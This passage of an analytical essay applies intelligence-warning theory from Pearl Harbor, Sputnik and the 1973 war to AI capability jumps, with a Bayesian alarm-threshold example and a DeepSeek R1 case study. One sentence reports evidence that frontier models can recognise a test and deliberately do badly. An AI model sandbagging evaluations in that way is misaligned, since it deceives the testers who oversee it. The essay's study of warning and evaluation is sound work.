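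Studies that begin from failures have a related weakness. They find analysts with fixed ideas, rival agencies and earlier false alarms, but these may be just as common before successful warnings, which are much harder to study. As a Hoover Institution essay puts it, "'Nothing happened' is the standard intelligence success." The US Army War College's War Room describes thwarted attacks as far more numerous than successful ones. This is plausible for terrorist plots, but without a count the hit rate is still unknown. Gat recognises part of the problem when he says that psychological explanations cannot account for differences between his cases, since all thirteen ended the same way. His cases are therefore a poor test of those explanations, but this does not show that the explanations are wrong.

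Avner Barnea, replying for INSS in March 2025, objects to treating surprise as almost unavoidable. He says that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned a year ahead that the Shah of Iran would fall, which gave Israel time to stockpile oil. Israel's domestic service uncovered a Jewish underground group's plan to destroy the al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. Neither success involved an army starting a war, so they do not contradict Gat's list.

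Barnea's more serious argument is that Israel has never properly tried to reform its intelligence system. The inquiry after 1973 recommended an independent intelligence adviser to the prime minister. The first one resigned after a year, complaining that he lacked resources and cooperation, and nobody replaced him. In 2003 a parliamentary committee asked for an intelligence unit in the prime minister's office, but the government did not create one. Barnea recommends learning from the United States, which reforms its agencies continually. Betts's comparison from 1973 and the American failures of 1998 and 2001 are strong reasons to doubt that this would be enough. But because Israel never properly carried out the proposed reforms, its record is not evidence that reform fails.

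In his response, Gat denies that he considers surprise nearly inevitable. He points out that partial warning can still be useful. In the days before the 1973 attack, Israeli intelligence thought war unlikely but reported the Syrian build-up accurately, and the army raised the number of tanks on the Golan from 77 to 177. Because of an alert earlier that year, which most people remembered as a false alarm, the army had also moved a reserve brigade's base closer to the front. Gat thinks the Golan would have fallen without the extra tanks, the agent's last-minute warning and the mobilisation that followed.

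### Waiting for certainty

If partial warning can be this valuable, it is dangerous to plan on receiving complete warning. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Regan Copple describes American officers trying to define "unambiguous warning" for a military plan. After more than 90 minutes, they were further from agreement than when they started. Copple argues that commanders at Pearl Harbor and in Israel waited for certainty when they already had reason to act, and that plans should rely on ambiguous warning instead.

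Even the warning before Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not convince everyone. American and British intelligence warned of it about three months ahead, and Russian field hospitals near the border were further evidence in the last days. Copple notes that France and Germany were still caught off guard because they did not believe Vladimir Putin was serious.

Following Copple's advice means responding to many false alarms, because ambiguous warnings are much more common than attacks. The advice works best for precautions that require few resources or are useful even without an attack, such as the tanks on the Golan, and it is close to Wohlstetter's case for preparing a range of responses. But Wirtz warns in *The Key to Intelligence Success* that by the time the evidence is clear, it is generally too late to act effectively.

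*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) describes these partial results by grading a warning on how accurate and timely the analysis was, how well the organisation passed it on, and how receptive the decision makers were. A warning can do well on one of these and badly on another. Improving one can also make another worse, as when analysts wait for more evidence and leave leaders less time.

Ikani uses 23 public records to apply the scheme to British warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The scheme is more informative than a verdict of success or failure, and its separate grade for communication suits Pearl Harbor, where the berth request never reached Hawaii. The three cases illustrate the scheme, but because the event happened in all of them, they don't show how often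 warnings succeed or how many are false.

### The five cases compared

The table sorts the main errors in the five historical cases by the three kinds of failure.

| Case | No evidence | Evidence misread | Warning not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | No decoded message named the target | Officers explained away the berth request, the submarine and the radar echo | Short received a warning of war but guarded only against sabotage |
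| V-2, 1939–1944 | Almost no news of the rocket for three years | Experts assumed solid fuel and calculated a weight of up to 100 tons | Little delay: bombers raided Peenemünde within four months of the alarm |
| Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957–1961 | No photographs of most of the Soviet Union until 1960 | Analysts inferred a large missile force from what factories could build | Eisenhower discounted warnings about the loss of prestige |
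| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | Little reliable evidence of Sadat's decision until the last night | Analysts took the build-up for an exercise | Leaders did not call up the reserves until the last morning |
| India, 1974 and 1998 | No firm evidence of the decision or the date | In 1998, analysts expected the new government to drop its promise | After estimating even odds in 1972, the agencies did less work on the question |

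In every row, some evidence was missing and some was misread, so a theory that allows only one of these is too simple. In all five cases officials knew of the general danger but lacked something more specific, such as a target, a date or the number of missiles. They filled the gap with an assumption about what was possible or sensible. The US Navy assumed that Pearl Harbor was too shallow for torpedoes, British experts assumed that a German rocket would burn cordite, and Israel assumed that its air force would deter Egypt from attacking.

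Better information usually settled the argument quickly once it arrived. Satellite photographs ended the missile gap, the wreckage in Sweden helped to establish the V-2's true weight, and one agent persuaded Israel's leaders to mobilise. This supports Levite and Dahl. Betts's emphasis on leaders fits these cases less well, because in most of them the experts and analysts made the worst mistakes and the leaders followed them. But these cases all involve a new technology, and leaders may depend more on experts for technical questions.

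The cases also call for different remedies. Before India's first nuclear test, hardly anyone was looking, so the obvious remedy would have been more effort. In 1973 the Israelis had plenty of reports but needed a second body to assess them. The missile gap was a false alarm, so a lower alarm threshold would have made it worse. Because all five cases are famous errors, they cannot show how often officials with equally untested assumptions turned out to be right.

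## What the theory predicts for jumps in AI capability

Historians and political scientists developed warning theory to explain attacks, but parts of it also apply to jumps in AI capability. A jump here means a rise in what AI systems can do that is much larger or earlier than decision makers expected. People who follow AI could easily rely on untested assumptions, as officials did in the five historical cases. The table lists six predictions and, for each one, an observation that would count against it.

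| | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signs exist before the jump | Public and company records from the months before contain nothing that made the jump more probable |
| 2 | More data helps little without a hypothesis to sort it | Analysts who get more data but ask the same questions catch more jumps without raising more false alarms |
| 3 | The people who hold the best signs are not the people who decide | Officials had the main evidence about as early as the developers' staff |
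| 4 | Decision makers discount warnings that contradict the prevailing view or follow false alarms | Equally well-supported warnings get equal weight, and a false alarm costs a source no more trust than its record justifies |
| 5 | Over-correction follows a surprise | Forecasts made in the year after a jump are about right or still too low |
| 6 | Preparations that do not depend on warning do better | Measures that wait for a warning usually prevent more harm for the same money |

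Writers on AI have already made parts of most of these predictions. The tests in the right-hand column and the claim that over-correction will follow a surprise in AI are inferences from the historical cases.

Testing these predictions requires forecasts that people wrote down beforehand, because whether something was a jump depends on what decision makers expected, and people misremember their expectations once they know the result. The tests also require records of uneventful periods that show how often similar signs led to nothing.

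### Signs and hypotheses

Langan Riekhof and Lin think that academic papers, patents and commercial activity provide ample early warning of new technologies. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* similarly says that indicators of a powerful change are everywhere, but that nobody can know AI's exact path. By contrast, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on American defence, argues that the United States can barely forecast the dangerous breakthroughs that AI may make possible in other technologies, and that other countries would try to keep any decisive ones secret.

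Both views could be right, since published work may show that a field is advancing without showing what it will produce. General excitement about AI is present almost all the time, so it would not count as a sign of a particular jump. If the only usable signs were in one company's private files, outsiders would have lacked evidence rather than misread it, which is what Kahn argued about Pearl Harbor.

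Langan Riekhof and Lin see the main difficulty as sorting the data to find the developments that matter. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says this is hard partly because officials struggle to turn a test score into a level of risk. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, often miss important abilities, and research on how AI might cause serious harm is at an early stage.

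With a hypothesis, an analyst knows which results to look for. *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (Bar, 2025) describes a method that Israeli intelligence used after 1973. Analysts proposed hypotheses, including far-fetched ones, and listed the signals that would appear if each were coming true. An analyst of AI might suppose, for example, that within a year a model will be able to run a chemistry laboratory unaided, and then ask which tests it would have to pass first. Research described by Stanford University (2026) supports moving between the general and the particular in this way. It found that people who think too abstractly fall back on stereotypes, while those who think too concretely miss trends.

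But "the concept" that misled Israel in 1973 was also a hypothesis. An analyst with only one hypothesis may sort the data neatly and still be wrong, so the method needs several competing hypotheses.

### The people who know and the people who decide

A company's staff usually use its most capable models before anyone else does. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that these internal uses are also among the least regulated. *The Closing Window* warns that without better reporting, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Those officials would be in a similar position to Kimmel, who did not receive the decoded messages.

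Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would receive reports from company staff and outside testers and pass them to groups with response plans ready. He stresses that discovering a risk is different from acting on it. The prediction applies mainly to governments, since a company's executives may have both the evidence and the power to delay a release. It must also mean that specialists had information that would have given ministers good reason to change their plans, since it would be trivial to say only that specialists know more than ministers.

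A warning may have little effect even when it reaches the right person. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (2026) cites research suggesting that organisations may fail to notice or act on faint early signs that conflict with their assumptions and routines. Langan Riekhof and Lin say officials may also ignore a warning that does not suit their agenda, or not care about it because it comes too early. It is reasonable to trust a source somewhat less after false alarms, as long as the loss of trust goes no further than the source's record justifies.

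### After the surprise

If a jump in AI lowers analysts' alarm threshold, they might treat each ordinary new model as another leap, much as American agencies inflated their missile forecasts after Sputnik. This prediction of over-correction would be wrong if the higher forecasts turned out to be accurate, or even too low, as they could in a field that keeps speeding up.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a shock would make developers more careful. It models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. In the model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a competitor compares leading with following. A limited disaster, or "warning shot", that raises everyone's estimate of the harm therefore does little to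 reduce the pressure to be first, although many people expect it to persuade competitors to slow down. It could speed up the race if each side thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's.

This is compatible with over-correction, which is about how readily people raise alarms. Sputnik made Americans more alarmed about Soviet missiles and more eager to build their own.

### Preparing without a warning

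Chorev divides military preparedness into basic measures that are always in place and emergency measures that are taken only after a warning. Israel suffered in 1973 mostly from a lack of emergency measures, because the warning it relied on came too late. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments are taking a similar risk with AI by ranking dangers by likelihood and impact and preparing for those at the top. An influenza pandemic headed the British list from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was.

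They propose asking instead which government powers and skills would be useful in many different crises. They considered four dangers: loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each danger, they set out to collect eight scenarios that differed as much as possible, then rated what a government could do in each. In most cases, they judged that a government could not acquire the abilities it needed in time unless it had already prepared.

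Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules that Mengesha and colleagues tried. When they counted only measures that would decisively end the crisis, containing the deployed AI system came first, passing in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions passed in just 4 per cent. They rightly treat these rankings as tentative, since they rated only 13 of 65 abilities, no more than twice each, and did the rating themselves.

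RAND researcher Jim Mitre told the Senate in March 2025 that the government should have plans ready for losing control of an AI system or for a Chinese lead (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). According to The Washington Times (2025), he asked what officials would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million elite programmers. RAND also runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants act out a meeting of the president's senior security advisers. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the investor Warren Buffett's rule that preparing for trouble counts and predicting it does not.

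None of these recommendations measures how much harm such preparations would prevent. The British influenza plans were also made in advance, and they failed because they suited only one kind of pandemic. The prediction is more plausible for measures useful in many kinds of crisis.

Companies' "if-then commitments" fall somewhere in between. A company decides in advance which safety measures it will take if a model shows a given dangerous ability. It needs a test that detects the ability, but it doesn't need to predict when the ability will appear.

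### Lanir's two kinds of surprise

In a 1983 book, the Israeli researcher Zvi Lanir distinguished situational from fundamental surprise. A situational surprise is an unexpected event that fits the victim's general picture of how things work, while a fundamental surprise shows that the picture is wrong. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, a study of a hospital's computer failure, lists three further differences. Nobody can say in advance what signs of a fundamental surprise to watch for. Information about the future can avert a situational surprise, but in a fundamental one the information itself shocks people. Fundamental surprises are also harder to learn from.

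Experts disagree about whether the Yom Kippur War was a fundamental or a situational surprise. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) recounts that Lanir called it fundamental because it showed Israelis that their image of their own military and social strength was false. Bar calls it situational because Israeli intelligence was already concentrating on the Egyptian and Syrian armies. Lanir's classification depends on which beliefs the war overturned, and Bar's on whether the agencies had been watching the threat. Bar's example of a fundamental surprise is the atomic bomb, which Japan's leaders had heard of but thought infeasible.

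An AI model that reached an expected test score a year early would be a situational surprise. A fundamental surprise would be a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for, or a discovery that progress does not depend on something officials believed it needed. This application to AI is an inference from Lanir's distinction, and it implies that indicators chosen in advance will help much more with situational surprises, because people have to imagine a development before they can choose indicators for it.

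The hospital's experience suggests why the deeper lesson may spread slowly. Its computers were down for 67 hours after a hardware failure. Staff remembered a similar failure 13 years earlier and at first treated this one as another hardware problem. Then they found that an abandoned project had changed the permissions on the start-up files, so the computer department could not restart the system. The department concluded that it did not fully understand what it was running, but most of the hospital did not learn that lesson. Woods, Dekker and colleagues describe people who noticed a fire overseas but thought it irrelevant until they had a fire themselves.

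After a jump in AI, officials may similarly blame one missed report without revising their beliefs about AI progress. To counter this, Shapira suggests that intelligence officers and commanders use warning to test their own side's assumptions, as well as to look for signs of what the enemy will do.

### Where the comparison with attack weakens

The attackers in Gat's list for INSS could choose when to strike, as Egypt did on Yom Kippur. Nobody times a general advance in AI to surprise officials, so they have a better chance of seeing it coming. A warning is also less likely to prevent a jump in AI capability than to prevent an attack, although a company can postpone a release. False alarms are therefore easier to recognise than they were for Israel in May 1973. Langan Riekhof and Lin add that a technology can be disruptive without anyone intending it.

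The comparison with attack is closer when countries compete. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argue that states will deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that this would require each side to see the other's progress clearly. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence, or it might miss a powerful new model design. Either country could also spread false information to make its progress look smaller.

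In 1941 the Japanese navy knew its own plan, so a spy could in principle have stolen it. AI developers may not know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it, and in that case there is no secret to steal. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold to AGI unknown and potentially unknowable. Testing also has limits. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, can recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Better tests might solve the problem of not knowing what a model can do, but more spying would not.

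AI progress also produces measurable trends, such as growth in computing power and in scores on repeated tests, which should make its general direction easier to forecast than a war. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude. AI Frontiers warns that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because progress also depends on better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. American analysts had a similar problem when they used the floor space of Soviet factories to forecast missile numbers.

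Company statements are hard to interpret because companies have reasons both to advertise their progress and to conceal it. Investors and customers want to hear about progress, but rivals may copy it and regulators may restrict it. In hindsight, it is clear that Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force and Japan hid its carriers, but a company may exaggerate in one announcement and conceal in the next. Statements that a company would make whether or not they were true deserve little weight, as did India's assurances before its 1998 tests. Admissions against the company's own interest deserve more, although a warning that a model is dangerous can also advertise its power. These points about companies are inferences, and evidence from actual cases may not support them.

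### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A government office reviews the evidence every quarter and decides whether to raise an alarm about a jump in the next three months. The chance of a jump in any quarter is 5 per cent. The office has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 20 per cent. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{jump}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.8\times 0.05}{0.8\times 0.05+0.2\times 0.95}\approx 0.17$$

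An alarm therefore means about a 17 per cent chance of a jump, and there are nearly five false alarms for each true one. Suppose the office then demands stronger evidence, which lowers its hit rate to 50 per cent and its false alarm rate to 5 per cent. An alarm now means about a 34 per cent chance, but the office misses half the jumps. These are the expected results over 400 reviews, which would include 20 jumps:

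| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps caught | 16 | 10 |
| Jumps missed | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms | 76 | 19 |
| Chance of a jump after an alarm | 17% | 34% |
| Chance of a jump after no alarm | 1.3% | 2.7% |

Signal detection theory's measure of separation, $d'$, is 1.68 at the lower threshold and 1.64 at the higher one. The office has become more cautious but no better at telling a coming jump from an ordinary quarter.

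As in Blum and Paté-Cornell's model of Pearl Harbor, a precaution is worth taking when the chance of the event multiplied by the loss avoided is more than the cost. If an alarm has a 17 per cent chance of being true, acting on it is better than doing nothing when the avoided loss is more than about six times the cost. The lower threshold adds 63 alarms to those from the higher one, and only six of them are true. Each extra alarm therefore has a less than 10 per cent chance of being true, so the lower threshold is the better choice only if the avoided loss is more than 10.5 times the cost.

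If the precaution costs $1 million each time, the expected net benefit over 400 reviews, in millions of dollars, is:

| Loss avoided per jump caught | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Precaution every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −28 | 11 | −320 |
| 8 | 36 | 51 | −240 |
| 20 | 228 | 171 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,508 | 971 | 1,600 |

In the last row, the office does best by taking the precaution every quarter and ignoring the alarm. On these figures, that is the best policy when the avoided loss is more than 77 times the cost of the precaution. This is the strongest case for preparations that do not depend on warning.

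Without any alarm system, a 5 per cent chance of a loss justifies a precaution that would prevent it, if the loss is more than 20 times the precaution's cost. Loss of control over AI could easily do that much damage, so the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reasonably argues that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should compel leaders to make the risk a priority. Whether a particular measure is worth taking still depends on how much of the danger it removes.

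The calculation leaves out the loss of trust after false alarms. With the lower threshold, the office would raise an alarm about once a year but be right only about once in six years. The chance that its first five alarms would all be false is 38 per cent, compared with 77 per cent if its alarms had no connection with real jumps. Because a worthless system is twice as likely to produce five false alarms in a row, an official who began by giving the system a 50 per cent chance of working should lower that to about one in three. Ignoring the sixth alarm altogether would discount it more than the evidence justifies.

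A 17 per cent alarm could justify extra tests or an urgent briefing, which would do little harm if the alarm were false. It would be a poor reason to sabotage another country's data centres, because a mistaken attack could lead to retaliation and escalation, as AI Frontiers warns. Under Mehta's proposal, safety requirements would tighten gradually as AI progress sped up, and immediately if a model crossed a preset danger threshold.

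## Washington's surprise at DeepSeek in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best in the world, at mathematics and programming. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. DeepSeek had published most of the relevant evidence before this reaction, so researchers can check what an attentive official could have known.

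### What DeepSeek had published

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. It releases its models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

| Date | Release | What readers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepSeekMoE paper | A design that uses only a small part of the model for each piece of text |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath paper | The training method that DeepSeek later used for R1 |
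| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | The design worked in a large model |
| November 2024 | R1-Lite preview | DeepSeek had a model that reasoned at length before answering, as o1 did |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 and its technical report | The computing cost, and the existence of an "R1 series" |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | The weights, the method and the test scores |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) was the most informative of these. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had improved V3's reasoning with the help of "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models". More than three weeks before R1's release, readers of the report could learn that it existed in some form.

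The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how it turned V3 into a reasoning model. For each problem the model produced 16 answers, and a program scored each one, mostly by checking whether it was correct. Training then made the better answers more likely, in proportion to

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. In a first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek used no worked solutions by humans. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

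The finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, against 79.2 for o1. It was slightly behind o1 in competitive programming, and further behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.7 per cent) and short factual ones (30.1 against 47). By Friday 24 January it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one version of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' blind votes. Nvidia's shares fell the following Monday.

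### Who was surprised

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and the *Hoover Daily Report* later used the same comparison. The comparison only partly fits, because the Soviet Union reached orbit first, while DeepSeek was catching up with a model OpenAI had previewed in September 2024.

Some leading AI researchers were calmer. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued within days that V3 roughly fit the steady fall in training costs. In February Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, praised the work but said that it used known techniques and that claims about its cost were exaggerated. Both men had a commercial reason to play down a rival, and both spoke after the event, when hindsight can make it seem predictable.

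Langan Riekhof and Lin use DeepSeek's R1 model as their main case study of technological surprise. They say it shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who could follow China's progress through papers, patents and commercial activity. They blame the shock on too little contact between officials and researchers, and on a failure to imagine that Chinese engineers might take a different approach.

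The published record supports their claims about the open indicators, but their evidence about who was surprised is thinner. To show that policymakers were shocked, they cite the Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough*, an interview with their colleague Amy Zegart published almost six months later. A December 2024 survey of researchers would be much better evidence that most of them expected something like R1.

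Lack of contact also cannot fully explain the surprise, because technology leaders and investors had the access that officials lacked and R1 still blindsided them. Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek's Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* calls DeepSeek "an open secret to many" and points out that AI companies and equity analysts study competitors' papers closely. More meetings between officials and researchers might therefore not have been enough. The article partly blames an assumption that American dominance was secure.

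### The assumption about chips

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply by slowing the links between chips, but the government restricted it as well in October 2023. Many outsiders concluded that Chinese companies would fall further behind.

DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links by having chips exchange data while calculating during training, and by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones. Langan Riekhof and Lin call this "hardware-aware software". They say programmers had known the approach for decades but neglected it while chips kept getting cheaper, and that outsiders wrongly assumed better hardware was always the answer.

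The British rocket experts of 1943 made a similar mistake when they calculated the V-2's weight on the assumption that it had to burn cordite. The assumption about chips was less wrong, because an H800 calculates about as fast as the chip it replaced and DeepSeek needed two thousand of them. DeepSeek's success showed that a company could approach the frontier without the best chips, but not that computing power had stopped mattering.

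Zegart and Emerson Johnston identified another assumption, that China depended on American universities for its best researchers. In a brief for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they traced the careers of more than 200 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had some experience in the United States, and most of them had returned to China. According to the Hoover Institution, they conclude that export controls may slow Chinese AI but will not stop it.

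### What $5.6 million paid for

The figure that caused most of the excitement, $5.576 million, came from the V3 report. It is the cost of the 2.788 million chip-hours used for training, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

The hours are believable. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for training at six operations per active parameter per token:

$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx3.3\times10^{24}$$

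This works out to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip over the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training run. That is roughly a third of an H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, an ordinary level of efficiency. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) did a similar check with general formulas and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours.

The dollar figure was honest but covered only part of DeepSeek's spending. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs. It also left out salaries, and it counted two months' rent for the 2,048 chips, which is far less than the price of buying them. Only 5,000 of the hours were for the final stage of training, in which V3 learned from the R1-series model, and those hours did not include training that model. A later revision of the R1 paper puts the additional cost of R1 at $294,000, again at rental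 prices and apparently without the preliminary experiments on a smaller model. The revision also acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have benefited indirectly from OpenAI's spending.

Many people compared V3's $5.6 million with the cost of GPT-4, which *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, puts at $50–100 million, or 9 to 18 times as much. Much of that difference came from progress across the whole industry, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in 2022 with older chips and methods. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closer match for V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. By that comparison, DeepSeek's saving was still large but much less surprising.

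### A jump or a trend

o1 could already do nearly everything R1 could, so R1 did not advance the frontier. It showed how close an open Chinese model had come, but the gap had been narrowing for some time. On a composite of four benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from early 2023, only in July 2024. Five months later, V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. The gap had therefore nearly closed before R1, and the cost estimate that alarmed investors in late January had been public for a month.

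However, *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. DeepSeek was therefore somewhat ahead of the trend, and a forecaster who had extended that trend would also have been a little surprised.

Washington was surprised mostly because it had been slow to notice an existing trend. Whether R1 also counts as a capability jump depends on what decision makers expected, and the best evidence for that is the later testimony of people like Langan Riekhof and Lin. If officials did think China was years behind, R1 was a jump to them but a modest step to people who followed the field. Sputnik had similarly surprised Congress more than the CIA.

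### How far behind the Chinese models are

The US government published its own test results on 30 September 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all of them and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and hacking. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance.

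Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the test results showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". But they are poor evidence of how DeepSeek compared in January, because the American models tested included GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August. Even the newest DeepSeek model in the test was an update of V3.

CAISI's later work measures the gap in months. It treats models as students sitting an exam, and estimates an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta$ for each task, so that the probability of solving the task is

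$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

It then estimates when the best American models had the same ability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put V4 about eight months behind, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of two months. These figures could both be computed correctly, because V4 equalled the best American model on one mathematics contest but scored 44 per cent against 78 on a private test of translating software between programming languages. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put another Chinese model level with an American one released six months earlier.

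Others measure the gap differently. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Alexander Barry, does the same for hacking ability alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days earlier a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score.

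| Date | Source | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| July 2026 | NIST | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | The best at each time | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open models generally | 4.4 months |
| Autumn 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 (hacking only) | 6–7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

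All the models named in the table are Chinese, so the best Chinese models were about three to seven months behind in late 2026, depending on the test. The true gap is probably wider, because these figures compare released models, and companies can use their newest models internally before releasing them. The figures don't show a clear trend, since each source measures something different.

### Did Washington overreact?

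The GovCIO Media opinion article *The DeepSeek Saga Analyzed as a Cognitive Weapon* argues that the panic itself was the damage. It fits the episode to a six-stage scheme from Chinese military writing on influence campaigns and warns that China has now seen how easily one AI story can shake American markets. The episode could fit this scheme without anyone having planned it, and R1's abilities were real. But the market's fall looks excessive. Investors feared that cheap training would reduce demand for chips, but by July Nvidia was worth more than before the fall.

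The alarm was also partly justified, because Chinese models were spreading. By September 2025 NIST had found that downloads of DeepSeek's models were up nearly 1,000 per cent since January. Many of the proposed responses were moderate. Zegart and Johnston wanted the United States to worry about talent as well as chips, and Zegart favoured more open American research. Mozilla records that Washington debated a ban in this area in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

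If anything, officials relaxed too soon after DeepSeek, whereas American agencies raised their missile forecasts after Sputnik in 1957 and took years to lower them. Lutnick was dismissing DeepSeek by the end of September 2025. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a lead of six to twelve months. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which ranked above Anthropic's recent flagship Opus 4.8 in a general ranking of text models, and Axios suggested that the American lead might have collapsed.

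Its headline was overstated. Within a week, British and American government testers found K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October its successor, K3.1 Pro, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026), but by Raschka's count it was still three months behind the best closed model in December. The estimated gap of six to twelve months was therefore too long by some measures and about right by others, and the fright of 2025 had certainly not made it alarmist.

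### What the case says about the predictions

The DeepSeek case strongly supports the prediction that signs exist before a jump, since the public V3 report made a strong reasoning model from DeepSeek much more probable. The case also supports the claim that data helps little without a hypothesis, because investors who had read the papers were still unprepared. The evidence for that claim would be stronger if some analysts had been asking in 2024 what China could do with weaker chips and had been demonstrably better prepared.

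The prediction that the people who see the best signs are not the people who make the decisions fits this case only loosely. DeepSeek's staff saw R1's results first, but officials could read the V3 report on the same day as everyone else. They lacked the knowledge or the time to see why it mattered. Kimmel, by contrast, could not have read the decoded messages.

The stock market briefly over-corrected, but the government did not over-correct its estimates of Chinese AI. The record contains no specific warning about DeepSeek that reached a senior official and got too little weight, so "neglect" describes what happened better than "discounting". The case also provides no test of whether preparations that need no warning work better, because nobody had made any for a cheap and capable Chinese model that anyone could download.

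## How forecasts of AI capability compared with results

Evidence of what officials expected before DeepSeek's R1 comes mostly from what people said afterwards. The record for AI test scores is better because forecasters have been recording their expectations, with probabilities, since 2021. Their forecasts can show whether there were signs before jumps in AI capability, and whether the people watching for those jumps lacked evidence or misjudged it.

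### Two tests of 2021

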